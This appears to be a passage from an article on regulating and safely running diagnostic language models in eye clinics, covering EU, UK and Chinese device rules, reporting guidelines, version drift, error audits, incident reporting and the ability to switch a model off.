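| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

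Before August 2028, a diagnostic model still has to comply with the device law. A system already on the market by then has to meet the new high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly, or by 2030 if it is for use by public authorities. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, though the regulation doesn't give that example.

The rules for medical devices could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery there, but not medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI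 Act* (2025), a timeline it updated that month.

#### United Kingdom and China

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also cover software with a medical purpose, even when a doctor can check its advice. As of 2025, manufacturers could place some diagnostic software in the lowest class and declare its conformity themselves, but the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, planned to move much of this software into higher classes. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

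In 2021, China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, issued guidance on classifying medical AI software. Under this guidance, software that analyses data from medical devices for a medical use is itself a medical device. It belongs in the highest class if it supports clinical decisions, for example by identifying lesions, and its algorithm is not yet well established. Software that works only from patients' complaints or the conclusions of examination reports is generally not a medical device.

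A text-only model like Ophtha-LLaMA2 could therefore be a device in the EU and Great Britain but qualify for an exemption in the United States. In China, it could fall outside device regulation if its input counts as a report's conclusion rather than device data. Its errors would be equally dangerous in all four places. Developers need to check whether the British and Chinese rules have since changed before relying on these classifications.

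### What researchers should report

Four reporting guidelines cover different stages of testing:

| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks authors to report, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or evaluation of a language model in health care | Model version, training data, prompts, settings and how people judged the output |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the cases came from, who was left out, the reference standard and how the data were split |
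| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients | How clinicians used the system, errors, harm and changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Software version, handling of poor inputs, the clinician's role and an analysis of errors |

These guidelines make weaknesses easier to find. If Zhao and colleagues had followed a guideline like TRIPOD-LLM for Ophtha-LLaMA2, readers could have expected details of the clinical evaluations that the paper mentions. A study of the Beijing clinic should report the drop in use as well as the AUC, since how clinicians use a system is central to DECIDE-AI.

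Complete reporting doesn't prove that a model is safe. A paper can follow every item in the guidelines and still describe a model that misses a third of retinal detachments, or a test that included only 12 detachments. The guidelines list what to disclose but don't set a minimum sensitivity or sample size. A hospital should therefore use a completed checklist to help judge the results, and still compare those results with its own limits.

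### Updates, withdrawals and drift

A model can get worse without anyone at the hospital changing it. Companies continuously update commercial language models, and Wang and colleagues warn that studies using the same model name may therefore have tested different systems. They want researchers to report the date of access, the interface, the prompt and the settings. A hospital should store the same details with every output and, if possible, use a dated version that the supplier has agreed not to alter.

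Suppliers also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with the one used in the Freiburg system. A contract should guarantee enough notice to test a replacement, and the clinic needs a way to work without the model if testing takes longer than expected.

It helps to keep a private set of cases with reliable diagnoses and run every new version of the model on it. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough. If the old version makes 20 errors in 400 cases, a new one could correct 12 of them and make 12 others, leaving accuracy at 95%. The new version would be more dangerous if the corrected errors were slips in describing mild cataracts and the new ones were missed retinal detachments. Someone should therefore read every case on which the two versions disagree.

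In the United States, the FDA can approve a plan for certain future changes along with the original device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for each one. The hospital still needs to know when a change is made so that it can rerun its own cases.

Drift means that a model becomes less accurate because its cases or surroundings have changed, for example after the clinic buys a new scanner. Most live cases have no independent diagnosis to check the model against, so the first signs of drift are usually indirect. If the share of reports that mention fluid jumps from 20% to 30% in the week after a software update, someone should look at the scans, though the cause may be harmless, such as a new group of patients. A fall in corrections may mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

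*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) recommends tracking referrals and treatment as well as monitoring the software. A model may flag the right patients while a fault in the booking system keeps them from getting appointments, and an audit that only compares reports with scans would miss this.

### Audits, incidents and the off switch

Indirect signs can't replace regular audits, in which specialists compare a random sample of signed reports with the original scans. Suppose a clinic accepts a serious error rate of 1%, audits 200 reports a month and investigates if it finds six or more serious errors. With a true rate of 1%, it would find about two serious errors a month and raise a false alarm roughly once every five years. If the rate tripled to 3%, it would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and 80% within two.

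A clinic that produces 2,000 reports a month would sign about 120 with serious errors in those two months. If that is too many, it can audit more reports or lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. It should also audit extra reports from new scanners and on rare diseases, which a random sample of 200 may barely include. It should calculate the error rate for these extra reports separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

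Staff should be able to report an error in a minute or two without fear of blame. A useful incident report records the input, the model's draft, the signed report, the software version and what happened to the patient. Many hospitals will need to change how they store diagnostic reports, because if the system keeps only the signed version, nobody can tell whether the model invented a finding or the doctor added it.

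Some incidents must also go to regulators. In the EU, device manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A model that isn't legally a device may fall outside these reporting systems, so the hospital should agree on an equivalent arrangement with the supplier. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans under the AI Act by 2 September 2027.

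Someone at the hospital must be able to switch the model off immediately, without waiting for the supplier or a committee. A sensible rule would let any senior doctor on duty suspend it, but require a documented investigation and a new test before restarting it. The clinic should practise working without the model a few times a year. If the clinic has booked more patients because drafts save time, it also needs a plan to reduce appointments while the model is off, or managers will be reluctant to let anyone suspend it.

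Switching the model off doesn't correct the reports it has already influenced. If a clinic signs 500 reports a week and the fault could have started at any time since an update four weeks ago, staff may need to recheck about 2,000 reports. They can start with patients whose treatment the clinic postponed.
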